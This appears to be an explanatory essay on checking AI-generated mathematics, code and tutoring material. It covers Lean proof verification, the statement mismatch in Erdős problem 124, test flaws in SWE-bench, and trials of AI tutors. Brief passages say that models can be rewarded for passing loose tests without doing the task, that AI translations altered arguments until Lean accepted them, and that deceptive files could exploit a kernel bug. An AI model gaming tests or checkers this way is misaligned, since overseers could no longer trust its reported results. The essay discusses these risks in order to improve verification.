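The run took place in December 2025, and newer systems do better. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that in February, mathematicians released ten lemmas from their current research as a test, and most of the assessors accepted Aletheia's solutions to six. In August, OpenAI published results on ten open problems and attached proofs that a computer could check, so readers did not have to rely on a language model's approval.

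### What happens when a model acts on bad feedback?

Like many systems, Aletheia passes its checker's criticisms to the component that revises the solution, so a false criticism may lead the model to change something that was right. Kumar and colleagues measured this using instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as a response's length, format or keywords. They had a model respond to the instructions, gave it feedback, let it revise once and counted how many of the 1,664 requirements it met. They repeated the experiment with factual questions and school arithmetic.

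| | Requirements met | Factual answers correct | Arithmetic solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Feedback from an uninformed judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Feedback from an informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Told only to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Feedback from a true list of faults | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On the instructions, the uninformed judge saw the response but not the task. After receiving its reports, the model fixed 90 unmet requirements and broke 331 that it had already met. When told only to revise, the model fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge's feedback therefore didn't help the model fix more requirements, and it made the model break about six times as many. The judge had wrongly called more than half of the 331 broken requirements faults, and the model broke the rest while editing something else.

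When the judge reviewed responses without seeing the task, the share of requirements met across 300 responses fell from 85% to 73% after one round of feedback and to 68% after three. A judge would normally be shown the task, but it may not receive requirements that sit in a developer's instructions. Hiding only the requirements did nearly as much damage, lowering the share by 8 points on the same responses.

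In the arithmetic tests, the model spoiled 69 of its 265 correct solutions when told only to revise. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can reread an instruction to see what it missed, but has nothing new to consult when it revisits a finished calculation, so asking it to revise mostly prompts it to change a correct answer. They did not test this explanation, but Huang and colleagues also found that models spoiled correct answers when asked to review them.

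A judge that sees the task can still give harmful feedback. The informed judge in the table, a Gemini model, slightly lowered arithmetic scores because only about 20% of its complaints there were justified. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was the informed judge, its feedback raised scores on all three tasks, by 7 points on the instructions, 16 on the factual questions and 6 on arithmetic. Without the material it needed, Haiku also lowered scores on all three.

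Anyone building such a loop should therefore measure how many of the judge's complaints are true before letting a model act on them. Acting only on the uninformed judge's most serious complaint reduced the damage by about 60% but still left the responses worse than before.

### When experts' opinion is the only standard

A program could check the complaints about length or keywords, but many judgments have neither such a program nor a reference answer. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested models on one such judgment, deciding which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs for which the researchers had strong confidence in the label.

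An experienced researcher would agree with the labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Guessing would average 50%, and with only 92 pairs it could reach 60% by chance.

The test may understate what models can do. A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and objected that the model used little reasoning and no web search. More effort might improve both the labels and the models' choices.

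None of the repairs in this section solves the main difficulty, which is determining which proposal would lead to better results. A second model or a majority vote can show whether models agree, and training on the labels could teach a model to predict what researchers prefer. The labels record which proposal experienced people liked better after a short discussion, and a model that disagreed with them might occasionally be right. To find out, someone would have to carry out both projects and compare the results.

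## What do tests and proof checkers guarantee?

A program can check a proof or run a piece of software, but no program can determine which of two research proposals will lead to better results. The external checker certifies that the output meets the specification, but it can't establish whether the specification matches what people wanted.

A proof that passes a proof checker covers every case its statement mentions, so the remaining doubt is mostly about whether the statement expresses the intended claim. Software tests try only a handful of cases, and a program that passes them may still fail on the rest.

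### How does Lean check a proof?

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. In Lean, one of the best known, a user states a theorem and then writes a proof, usually with tactics, which are small programs that fill in routine steps. Each tactic has to produce a full derivation, which a small program called the kernel checks against fixed rules of logic. According to the Lean Language Reference, a bug in a tactic therefore doesn't threaten the soundness of the system.

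One step in the worked solution went from x² = 4 to x = 2 by halving the 4. Lean would catch this because it requires a rule that leads from the first line to the second. The rule "if x² = a, then x = a/2" is false, so it has no proof, and Lean's kernel would reject any solution that relied on it.

A longer proof takes longer to check, but the kernel is no more likely to accept an invalid proof because it is long. The kernel applies the same rules to every step, whereas a reviewer's occasional mistakes add up over many steps. The author's reliability doesn't affect the check either. If a model writes 99 invalid proofs and one valid one, the kernel rejects the 99.

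The kernel itself can have bugs. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes a fix for a bug that a deliberately deceptive file could have exploited, and Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) lists three more bugs that AI testing had found. For an important result, it is worth also running a second kernel written by someone else, since the two are unlikely to share a bug.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines

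According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, and Wiles took about a year to repair it.

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published the first complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude wrote about 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. People occasionally suggested priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

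The agents made many mistakes. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that on the last day, one agent approved a false lemma. Another agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. Even without the second agent, the lemma could not have corrupted the result, because Lean would have rejected every attempt to prove it. The agents reviewed one another's statements mainly to avoid wasting time on false ones.

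The platform the agents were using marked the theorem as proved when the last piece was finished. But the platform had checked each of the 29,511 theorems separately, assuming that any other theorems used in that theorem's proof were true. The team therefore recompiled everything from source as a single project. The build would have failed if any proof had contained a gap or assumed anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. They then ran two tools written by other people. Comparator confirmed that the proved theorem exactly matched the one in a short reference file, and replayed the whole proof through the kernel. Nanoda, an independent version of the kernel, also accepted the proof.

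The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends comparator when a proof's author might be trying to mislead, and it includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that category. Even then, the user has to trust that the reference file states the intended theorem. That is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, because its statement fits on one line and uses only whole numbers, addition and powers.

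Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare some of the proof's intermediate theorems with the papers they came from. Several cover only the special case that the proof needs, though none of the differences turned out to be a mathematical error. These restrictions don't weaken the final theorem, but anyone who cites an intermediate result as the general theorem of the same name would be claiming more than Lean checked.

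### Errors in the published proofs

The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. Its original proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) announced a Lean version of 43.1 million lines, which the company's staff and dozens of AI agents produced in 24 days.

The work exposed many problems in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and missing conditions, but 34 were noteworthy departures from the published record that the team had to resolve. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the classification depends on. Its 1986 proof relied on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. The theorem is true, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues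 say in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that their version reaches it by another route.

For forty years, mathematicians had a correct theorem with a faulty proof, much as the lesson had the correct answer ±2 with a faulty step. The project team found the flaw because they followed the published argument closely. A team that proved the theorem in an unrelated way would have confirmed the result without finding the flaw in the 1986 paper.

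When someone publishes a written proof alongside Lean code, Lean's acceptance establishes the formal theorem but not that the written argument works. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI system translating a written proof can change the argument until Lean accepts it. They report that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. Readers who want to learn from the written argument need someone to check it separately.

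Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can resolve the ambiguities in all mathematical writing, so no program can faithfully translate every possible text. A mathematician can still read a particular statement and confirm that it is right.

### When is the formal statement wrong?

Reading the statement takes some care. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts the statement as meaningful, but its kernel will never accept a proof of it.

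The opposite mistake, making the formal statement too weak, is more dangerous because it makes the proof easier, whereas a statement that is too strong usually gets noticed when the proof fails. Suppose the formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem covered only exponents divisible by 4. Fermat proved the case n = 4, and the others follow at once, because, for example, a⁸ + b⁸ = c⁸ is the same as (a²)⁴ + (b²)⁴ = (c²)⁴. Lean would accept this short proof, and someone could mistakenly announce it as a proof of the full theorem.

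The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is much harder to read than that of Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard counts about 5,600 lines of definitions that someone would have to check to be sure the statement is right, including definitions of the 26 "sporadic" groups that fit no general pattern. That is far less to read than the whole project, about one line in every 7,700, but as of mid-November Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the sporadic groups.

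Buzzard considers the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on the list, so if a faulty definition had left a real group off, the theorem would be false and the proof would have failed. But a definition that was too broad could let extra groups onto the list without making the proof fail, so there is still a reason to read the definitions.

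Sometimes the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Buzzard reports in a post on Xena that this is true of about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that has been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" next to the title could easily assume that it did.

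### What happened with Erdős problem 124?

In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, solved a problem of Paul Erdős that a public website listed as open. The proof was correct and Lean accepted it, but the problem it solved was easier than the one Erdős and three co-authors had posed in 1996.

Take a few whole numbers, called bases, for which the sum of 1/(d − 1) over each base d is at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 meet this condition, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The problem is whether every large enough whole number can be written as a sum of powers of the bases, using each power of each base at most once.

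The answer depends on whether 1 counts as a power. In the easy version it does, since 3⁰ = 4⁰ = 7⁰ = 1, and the available numbers are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. By Brown's criterion, if such a list starts with 1 and no later number exceeds the sum of the numbers before it by more than 1, then every positive whole number is a sum of numbers from the list.

The list always passes. Let x be the next number on it. For a base d, the powers already listed add up to

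1 + d + … + dᵐ⁻¹ = (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1)

where dᵐ is the first power of d not yet listed, so dᵐ is at least x. Each base has therefore contributed at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Since the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, the bases together have contributed at least x − 1, and x exceeds that sum by at most 1.

The harder version excludes 1, and possibly other small powers, and requires that the bases have no factor common to all of them. For bases 3, 4 and 7, the list of powers then starts 3, 4, 7, 9, and the sums miss 1, 2, 5, 6, 8 and others. Brown's criterion no longer applies, and the hard part is showing that the gaps eventually stop.

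Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who traced the mistake to Erdős, who had left out a key condition. Boris Alexeev, the Harmonic mathematician who ran the system, called the Lean translation faithful to the website's wording, the same article reports. Erdős sometimes stated problems unclearly, and Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, had to decide on the most sensible version of each unclear one, according to Quanta Magazine (2026).

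Nguyễn (2025) brought the result to a forum for Lean users in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*. Buzzard replied that the first step was to have someone who knew the Erdős problems confirm the statement. Bloom then explained that Erdős had asked two versions. The easy one appeared in two little-known problem collections in 1997, and the hard one in the original paper. Bloom added that Erdős may have meant the hard one all along and miswrote it, but this was speculation.

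The Lean code and the website agreed, so comparing them would not have revealed the gap. Someone had to go back to the 1996 paper to find it. Buzzard remarked on how short the solution was, and the formal statement was stronger than the question on the website. A short proof of more than was asked is a good reason to reread the question, even though a problem open for thirty years can turn out to be easy because nobody tried it, as Bloom thought likely here. Many of Aletheia's solutions to other Erdős problems also missed the intended question, so such gaps seem to be common.

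### What do passing tests show?

Programmers seldom prove that software is correct. They usually run it on chosen inputs and compare the results with what they expect, which means that tests sample a program's behaviour. Suppose a teacher wants a function that returns all the real solutions of ax² + c = 0, where a is not zero, and a model writes this in Python:

```
def solve(a, c):
    r = (-c / a) ** 0.5
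    return {r, -r}
```

The second line divides and takes a square root, and the third returns the root with both signs. The teacher tries four equations.

| Equation | Expected | Returned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x² − 12 = 0 | 2 and −2 | 2 and −2 | Pass |
| 3x² − 27 = 0 | 3 and −3 | 3 and −3 | Pass |
| x² − 25 = 0 | 5 and −5 | 5 and −5 | Pass |
| 3x² + 12 = 0 | No real solutions | Two complex numbers | Fail |

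The function contains the same mistake as the lesson's explanation, that an equation of this kind always has two solutions. The three passing tests didn't reveal it because each used an equation with two real solutions. A hundred more tests of the same kind wouldn't have revealed it either.

Tests chosen at random would do better here. If half of all the equations have no real solution, three random tests would all miss the fault only one time in eight. But random tests often miss rare faults. If a fault affects one input in a thousand, a thousand random tests would all miss it 37% of the time. A programmer who thinks about where the function might break, for example when −c/a is negative, can find its fault with one test.

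The first three tests are too loose because they pass an incorrect program. Tests can also be too strict. If the teacher's test required the function to return 2 before −2, or to use a helper function called `positive_root` that wasn't in the instructions, it would reject correct programs. One set of tests can have both faults.

### Which errors did people find in a popular benchmark?

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real open-source projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of a problem, and tries to fix the problem by changing the code. Hidden tests then check that the problem is gone and that existing features still work. The set is called "Verified" because OpenAI had software developers screen the tasks in 2024 to remove those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions.

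OpenAI re-examined the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. In another 26, they checked for features that the description didn't mention, and the other seven had miscellaneous faults. In one task, the tests tried to import a function by a name that wasn't in the description, so a model could fix the problem completely and still fail.

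Those 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, and the earlier screening had passed all of them. The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the other 362 tasks, because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are most likely. This also made the audit poorly suited to finding tests that are too loose, because models usually pass tasks with very loose tests.

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the passes. It asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written changes for three of the benchmark's projects and say whether they would merge each one, and if not, why. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. They approved only 68% of those, so METR treated 68% as a full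 score. A model whose changes were approved 34% of the time would therefore score 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. On average, the merge rate was about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. Some of the rejected changes broke other code or didn't fix the problem, without the tests catching it. Others worked but were badly written, which the tests were not designed to detect.

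The precision of these tests was therefore only about 50% if "correct" means fit to merge, and higher if it means only that the change fixes the reported problem. The agents were also at a disadvantage because, unlike human programmers, they couldn't revise their work after a maintainer's comments. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and current ones may do better. But a higher benchmark score alone wouldn't show that they do, since a model can raise its score without improving on anything the tests don't check.

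Loose tests matter even more when developers use them to train a model, because training can reward the model for passing a test without doing the task.

### When does a checker deserve trust?

People should read the specification and compare it with what they wanted. For Fermat's Last Theorem this takes a minute. For the classification it means reading thousands of lines of definitions, and for Erdős problem 124 it meant finding a paper from 1996. This is worth doing even when the proof is too long to read, because the specification is the one part the kernel can't check.

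Tests also have to cover the intended behaviour, including the difficult cases. Unlike a proof, which covers every case in its statement, a test suite covers only the cases its writers thought of. Reviewing samples of both the passing and the failing outputs, as METR and OpenAI did between them, shows whether the tests are too loose or too strict.

Finally, whoever wrote the output shouldn't write the check alone, because the same misunderstanding can end up in both. The teacher can avoid this by writing the tests from the exercise before looking at the model's code. A teacher who has just solved 3x² + 12 = 0 by hand will probably include that equation in the tests.

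## Do AI tutors teach better when given the solutions?

A teacher who has solved an exercise can give the solution to an AI tutor, a language model that helps students through conversation. The tutor's explanations should then contain fewer errors, because it doesn't have to solve the problem itself.

Several trials have measured how much students learn from tutors that had the solutions, and the results range from large gains to none. None of the trials tested the same tutor with and without the solutions, so the separate effect of the solutions is unknown. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a supplied solution keeps the tutor accurate on that problem. The tutor still has to find out what the student misunderstood and help at the right moment, and a student who gets the problem right with help may not be able to solve a similar one alone.

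### A physics tutor at Harvard

Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, reported one of the largest gains. They taught two lessons, on surface tension and fluid flow, to 194 students in a Harvard physics course. In the first week, one group worked through the lesson at home with a tutor built on GPT-4, while the other solved problems in class with an instructor's guidance. The groups swapped the following week, and everyone took a short test before and after each lesson.

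The researchers didn't trust GPT-4 to solve the lesson's problems without mistakes, so they put step-by-step answers in the tutor's prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts. They also found that written instructions alone didn't reliably make the model lead students through each problem one part at a time, so they built the platform to do that.

The median test score was 2.75 before the lessons, 3.5 after the class and 4.5 after the tutor, so students gained more than twice as much with the tutor as in class. They spent a median of 49 minutes with the tutor, compared with about 60 minutes of teaching in class. After adjusting for earlier test results and other differences, Kestin and colleagues put the tutor's advantage at 0.63 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary). Many students scored near the maximum, which hides some of the difference,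 and a method that accounts for this put the advantage at 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations. These figures come from the preprint. In the abstract of the published version, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), the researchers changed the preprint's claim that students learned "more than twice as much" to "significantly more".

The tutor's advantage may be somewhat inflated. Of the 194 students, 142 had test scores after the tutor's lesson and 174 after the class. If less committed students were more likely to skip the tutor's lesson at home, their absence would make the tutor look more effective than it was.

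The gain is also hard to credit to the solutions, because the classroom instructors presumably knew the answers too. Kestin and colleagues think the tutor did better mainly because it gave each student immediate feedback and let them work at their own pace. In a survey, 83% of the students rated the tutor's explanations at least as good as those of the course's human instructors. These ratings are encouraging, but students new to a topic may not notice errors in an explanation.

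### Two changes at once in Turkish classrooms

A larger trial, with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey, had a much less favourable result (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*). In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without any help. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

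The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some students had only their textbook and notes. A second group could also use GPT Base, an ordinary chat with GPT-4. A third had GPT Tutor instead, which gave hints and withheld answers, along with their textbook and notes. The table shows average scores, adjusted for differences between the groups.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
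|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

Compared with students who had only books, the GPT Base group scored 48% higher in practice and the GPT Tutor group scored 127% higher. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the students with only books, and the GPT Tutor group scored about the same.

An earlier version of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* includes both prompts for one exercise, in which students find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. GPT Base received the exercise and an instruction to help the student solve it. GPT Tutor also received the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and the four steps that lead to it. Teachers had added an opening question about the slopes of parallel lines and a likely mistake, giving the slope as 2 instead of 2/3. GPT Tutor's instructions were to ask for the student's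 own work first and never to reveal the full solution.

GPT Tutor therefore differed from GPT Base in at least two important ways, and the trial tested only two of the four possible combinations:

| | Free to give answers | Told to withhold answers |
|---|---|---|
| No solution supplied | GPT Base | Not tested |
| Teachers' solution supplied | Not tested | GPT Tutor |

GPT Base's error rate gives some idea of what the solutions contributed. Bastani and colleagues asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It answered correctly 51% of the time, used a wrong method 42% of the time, and used the right method but got the arithmetic wrong 8% of the time. They then estimated how each tutor's benefit depended on these error rates.

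Their estimates imply that on a problem GPT-4 always solved correctly, GPT Base raised practice scores by about 36 points out of 100 and GPT Tutor by about 34. On a problem where GPT-4 always used a wrong method, GPT Tutor still raised practice scores by about 36 points, while GPT Base lowered them by about 9. These figures are rough because they extend a straight-line estimate to its extremes, but they suggest that most of the difference in practice scores between the two tutors came from accuracy, which the supplied solutions should improve.

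Bastani and colleagues conclude, however, that the harm to exam scores came mainly from students using GPT Base as a crutch. By the same kind of estimate, students who practised with it would have lost about 3.5 points on the exam even if GPT-4 had never made a mistake, and GPT-4's errors account for roughly another 2 points. Students seem to have copied from GPT Base, since they mostly asked it for answers and its arithmetic slips lowered their practice scores about as much as its wrong methods did, although arithmetic slips should be easier to catch.

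The conclusion is plausible, but none of the exam estimates behind it is statistically significant at the 5% level, so the trial can't rule out that errors caused most of the loss. If copying was the main cause, a tutor that had every solution and gave them out freely would also leave students worse prepared.

Even though GPT Tutor had the solutions and the hints, the students who used it learned no more than the group with textbooks. The estimate makes a gain of more than about 2 points out of 100 unlikely. The students who used GPT Tutor believed it had improved their exam results.

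Current models would get most of these exercises right unaided, so supplying the solutions should improve accuracy less than it did in the 2023 trial. But a more accurate model would not stop students from copying.

A model can also write the solutions if it is good enough at the subject. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave 274 participants mathematics problems in four subject areas with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. The average learning gain was 17% with ChatGPT's help and 1.85% with no help, and the difference between ChatGPT and the human tutors could have been due to chance. However, people had to check and approve each piece of ChatGPT's help, as Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) point out in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*.

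### Who works out what the student got wrong?

A tutor that has the worked solution still needs to know how the student reached their answer. Suppose a student solves 3x² − 12 = 0 and answers only x = 2. The student may have reached x² = 4 and forgotten the negative root, or may have halved the 4 instead of taking its square root. The solution shows the tutor that −2 is missing, but not which mistake the student made. The tutor could find out by setting 3x² − 27 = 0, because a student who forgets the negative root will answer 3 and a student who halves will answer 4.5.

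The British mathematics platform Eedi builds this kind of diagnosis into its multiple-choice questions. The question writers link each of a question's three wrong options to a common misconception. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) describes a 2025 trial in which Google and Eedi used these questions to test LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching.

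When a student chose a wrong option, LearnLM's instructions were to guide the student with short questions and not to reveal the answer. It received the question, the student's choice, and explanations of the correct answer and the misconception behind the choice. It therefore started with the solution and much of the diagnosis. The researchers attribute part of its success to these inputs and warn that they are seldom available in subjects such as history and literature.

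The trial involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five schools. When they made a mistake, 91 students saw a hint that Eedi had written in advance for the misconception behind it. The other 74 chatted with a tutor. For each session, the platform randomly chose either a human tutor to write the messages or LearnLM to draft them. A human tutor checked every draft and could edit or replace it before the student saw it. The table gives the results, adjusted for how well the students had done before the trial.

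| Help after a mistake | Right on retrying the question | Right on the retry or a later question in the unit | Right on the first question of the next unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with human checking | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

The hints are the most informative comparison because they also addressed the misconception linked to the student's answer. Students who received them were still about 26 percentage points less likely to correct the mistake on the next attempt than students with a human tutor. Even when the diagnosis and explanation are sound, students apparently benefit a lot from conversation with a tutor.

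LearnLM's lead over the human tutors is less certain. It was 5.5 points on the next unit, but the plausible range runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. Students answered the next unit's question on the same day, so the result doesn't show what they remembered later. The trial also didn't test LearnLM without a person checking its messages.

The tutors sent 74% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. When they made changes, the most common reason was pacing, in 44% of cases. LearnLM often kept asking a student to explain an answer that was already right, and some students lost patience. In about 20% of cases the tutors adjusted the tone, often to make the message more personal, because LearnLM had no record of earlier sessions with the student.

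The researchers found only five drafts with factual errors, or 0.1% of the total. That is probably an undercount, because they checked only the drafts that human tutors had edited or rewritten, and so would have missed any error that a tutor approved. Some of the five errors had nothing to do with the solution. In one, LearnLM replied as though the student had called an event certain, and the human tutor changed the word to "impossible". The correct answer in the prompt couldn't prevent that mistake, because LearnLM had misread the student.

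### Four ways to use the same answer

In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) tested what a tutor should do once it has the solution by keeping the correct answer the same for everyone and varying how people received it. They recruited 400 adults online who couldn't yet write an equation for the fencing around a field, and gave them three practice problems. In one, a rectangular yard uses 500 feet of fencing and has a 10-foot gate that needs none, so the equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

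After each attempt, one group saw only the correct equation. A second group also saw a general explanation of it. A third saw that explanation plus a few sentences that the model Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote on the spot about their own error. The fourth group chatted with a tutor that used the same model. The tutor had the correct equation and the general explanation, but it asked questions first and stated the answer only if the person hadn't found it after six replies. Nobody checked the tutor's messages before people saw them.

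One person began with x + 2y = 500. The tutor asked for the perimeter without a gate, and the person answered correctly but then removed a whole side for the gate. The tutor asked whether the gate took up the whole side or only 10 feet of it, and the person wrote the right equation. The tutor could tell from the supplied answer that the earlier attempts were wrong, but it learned why from the person's replies.

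People in this group made 206 errors. The tutor had the right answer each time, but it led them to the correct equation after only 131 of the errors (64%). On a test straight afterwards, the group scored 9 points out of 100 higher on questions like those it had practised than the two groups that read explanations. It did no better on a question about a fence with a missing side, which the session hadn't covered, or on a harder question that combined several skills.

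This was better than the researchers' prediction that the conversation would bring no benefit. But the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048). The tutored group also practised for 13 minutes, compared with about 7 in the other groups, so some of the gain may come from extra practice.

Asher and colleagues found no evidence that explaining a person's own error improved test scores more than the general explanation did. Adding explanations also didn't reliably improve scores over showing the correct equation alone, although people rated the feedback as more helpful when it included them. The participants were all beginners, who may find explanations hard to use, and more advanced students might benefit more.

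### When should the tutor step in?

The tutor in that experiment started a conversation after every attempt. Many tutors wait for the student to ask, and students often don't. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the learning platform Khan Academy, over two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. They randomly chose which grades would use it in their daily remedial mathematics sessions. Khanmigo's instructions were to coach students and not to supply answers.

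Over a school year, the programme raised mathematics scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations, about the same as earlier estimates for Khan Academy without an AI tutor. In the second year, 96% of students sent Khanmigo at least one message. But the median student messaged it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake, and 14.5% of all messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The trial compared the whole programme with the schools' usual remedial teaching, so it can't isolate the tutor's effect. It shows that students often don't use a tutor when they need help, however accurate its explanations might be.

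*Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how much help a chemistry tutor built on GPT-4o gave students in 1,260 sessions. The tutor's prompt contained four planning questions for each problem, with their correct answers. It also included instructions never to solve the problem for the student and to give increasingly specific hints after a wrong answer.

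The researchers first replayed 150 moments when students were stuck, using three versions of the tutor's prompt. With the most basic version, the tutor gave away the answer in about half of its replies. With an added rule against giving answers, it asked a follow-up question every time. With the full prompt, its replies were more varied. A ban on answers therefore stops the tutor from giving too much help, but it includes no guidance on what to do when a question hasn't worked.

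Students were counted as recovering if their next reply was completely correct. In the original sessions, the odds of recovery fell by about 13% with each further turn a student remained stuck. Asking questions helped most at the start, and addressing the student's error became more useful the longer the difficulty lasted. When one of the planning questions had failed, students recovered 28% of the time if the tutor repeated the question and 40% if the tutor addressed their error.

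These records come from ordinary use, and GPT-4o's replies were not randomly assigned. GPT-4o may have addressed errors mainly when they were easy to identify, and such errors may also be easier to fix. Ahtisham and colleagues also measured only the student's next reply, not what the student learned. Still, the finding fits the edits in the LearnLM trial, where human tutors most often intervened because the model had asked too many questions.

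### What remains a week later?

Most of these experiments tested students within minutes or hours, but Oreopoulos and colleagues waited about a week. In their trial, more than 6,000 middle-school students practised mathematics for one class period on a platform called NUMI. All the students had videos, exercises and worked solutions, and a randomly chosen half also had an AI tutor that offered hints and led them through their mistakes step by step.

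The researchers also randomly varied whether students had to get three answers in a row right before moving on. Among students without the AI tutor, this rule raised the chance of getting such a streak on the first exercise by 29 percentage points, but it produced no detectable gain on the test a week later. A streak of correct answers in class was therefore a poor predictor of what students would remember.

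Students with the AI tutor worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but after a mistake they were more likely to get the next question right and needed fewer attempts to return to a correct answer. The effect on the later test was small. Among students who had to get three correct answers in a row, those with the tutor scored about 3 points out of 100 higher on the first type of question they had practised, and this difference was borderline statistically significant. On the matching question from a topic they hadn't practised, the tutor made essentially no difference.

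Even a 3-point gain is not trivial for a single class period, since the practice itself had an effect of about the same size. The gain can't have come from access to worked solutions, because the students without the tutor had those too.

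## Which parts of teaching material can be checked?

Several of the tutors in these trials relied on solutions or descriptions of common mistakes that people had supplied in advance. A model can write thousands of these, but someone still has to find the faulty ones before students use them. Judging a whole lesson at once is of limited use for this, because correct answers can distract a reader from a bad explanation. It is safer to check each part of the lesson separately, using the strongest check available for that part.

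| Part of the lesson | Strongest available check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Recalculate it or compare it with an independent answer key | A question that doesn't ask what the writer meant |
| Worked steps | Compare successive lines with an algebra program, then read the reasons | A bad reason, if the reader skims |
| Programming exercise | Run the reference program against the tests | Tests that also pass wrong programs |
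| Multiple-choice question | Test every option and count the right ones | Wrong options that no student would choose |
| Factual statement | Find the passage in the source material that supports it | Errors in the source |
| Difficulty, order and emphasis | A teacher's judgement | How a particular class will respond |

### Answers, steps and programs

For 3x² − 12 = 0, an algebra program can solve the equation and compare its solutions with the key. This catches a missing −2, which substituting the key's answers into the equation does not. Word problems are harder to check because someone has to turn the words into an equation. Worden and Heffernan (2026), in *Scaling, Demonstrating and Personalizing*, give the example of a bakery that used 560 kg of sugar last month and 30% more this month. A calculator can confirm that 560 × 1.3 is 728, but not that 1.3 is the right multiplier. If two people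 or two different models write the equation separately, any mismatch shows that the problem needs review.

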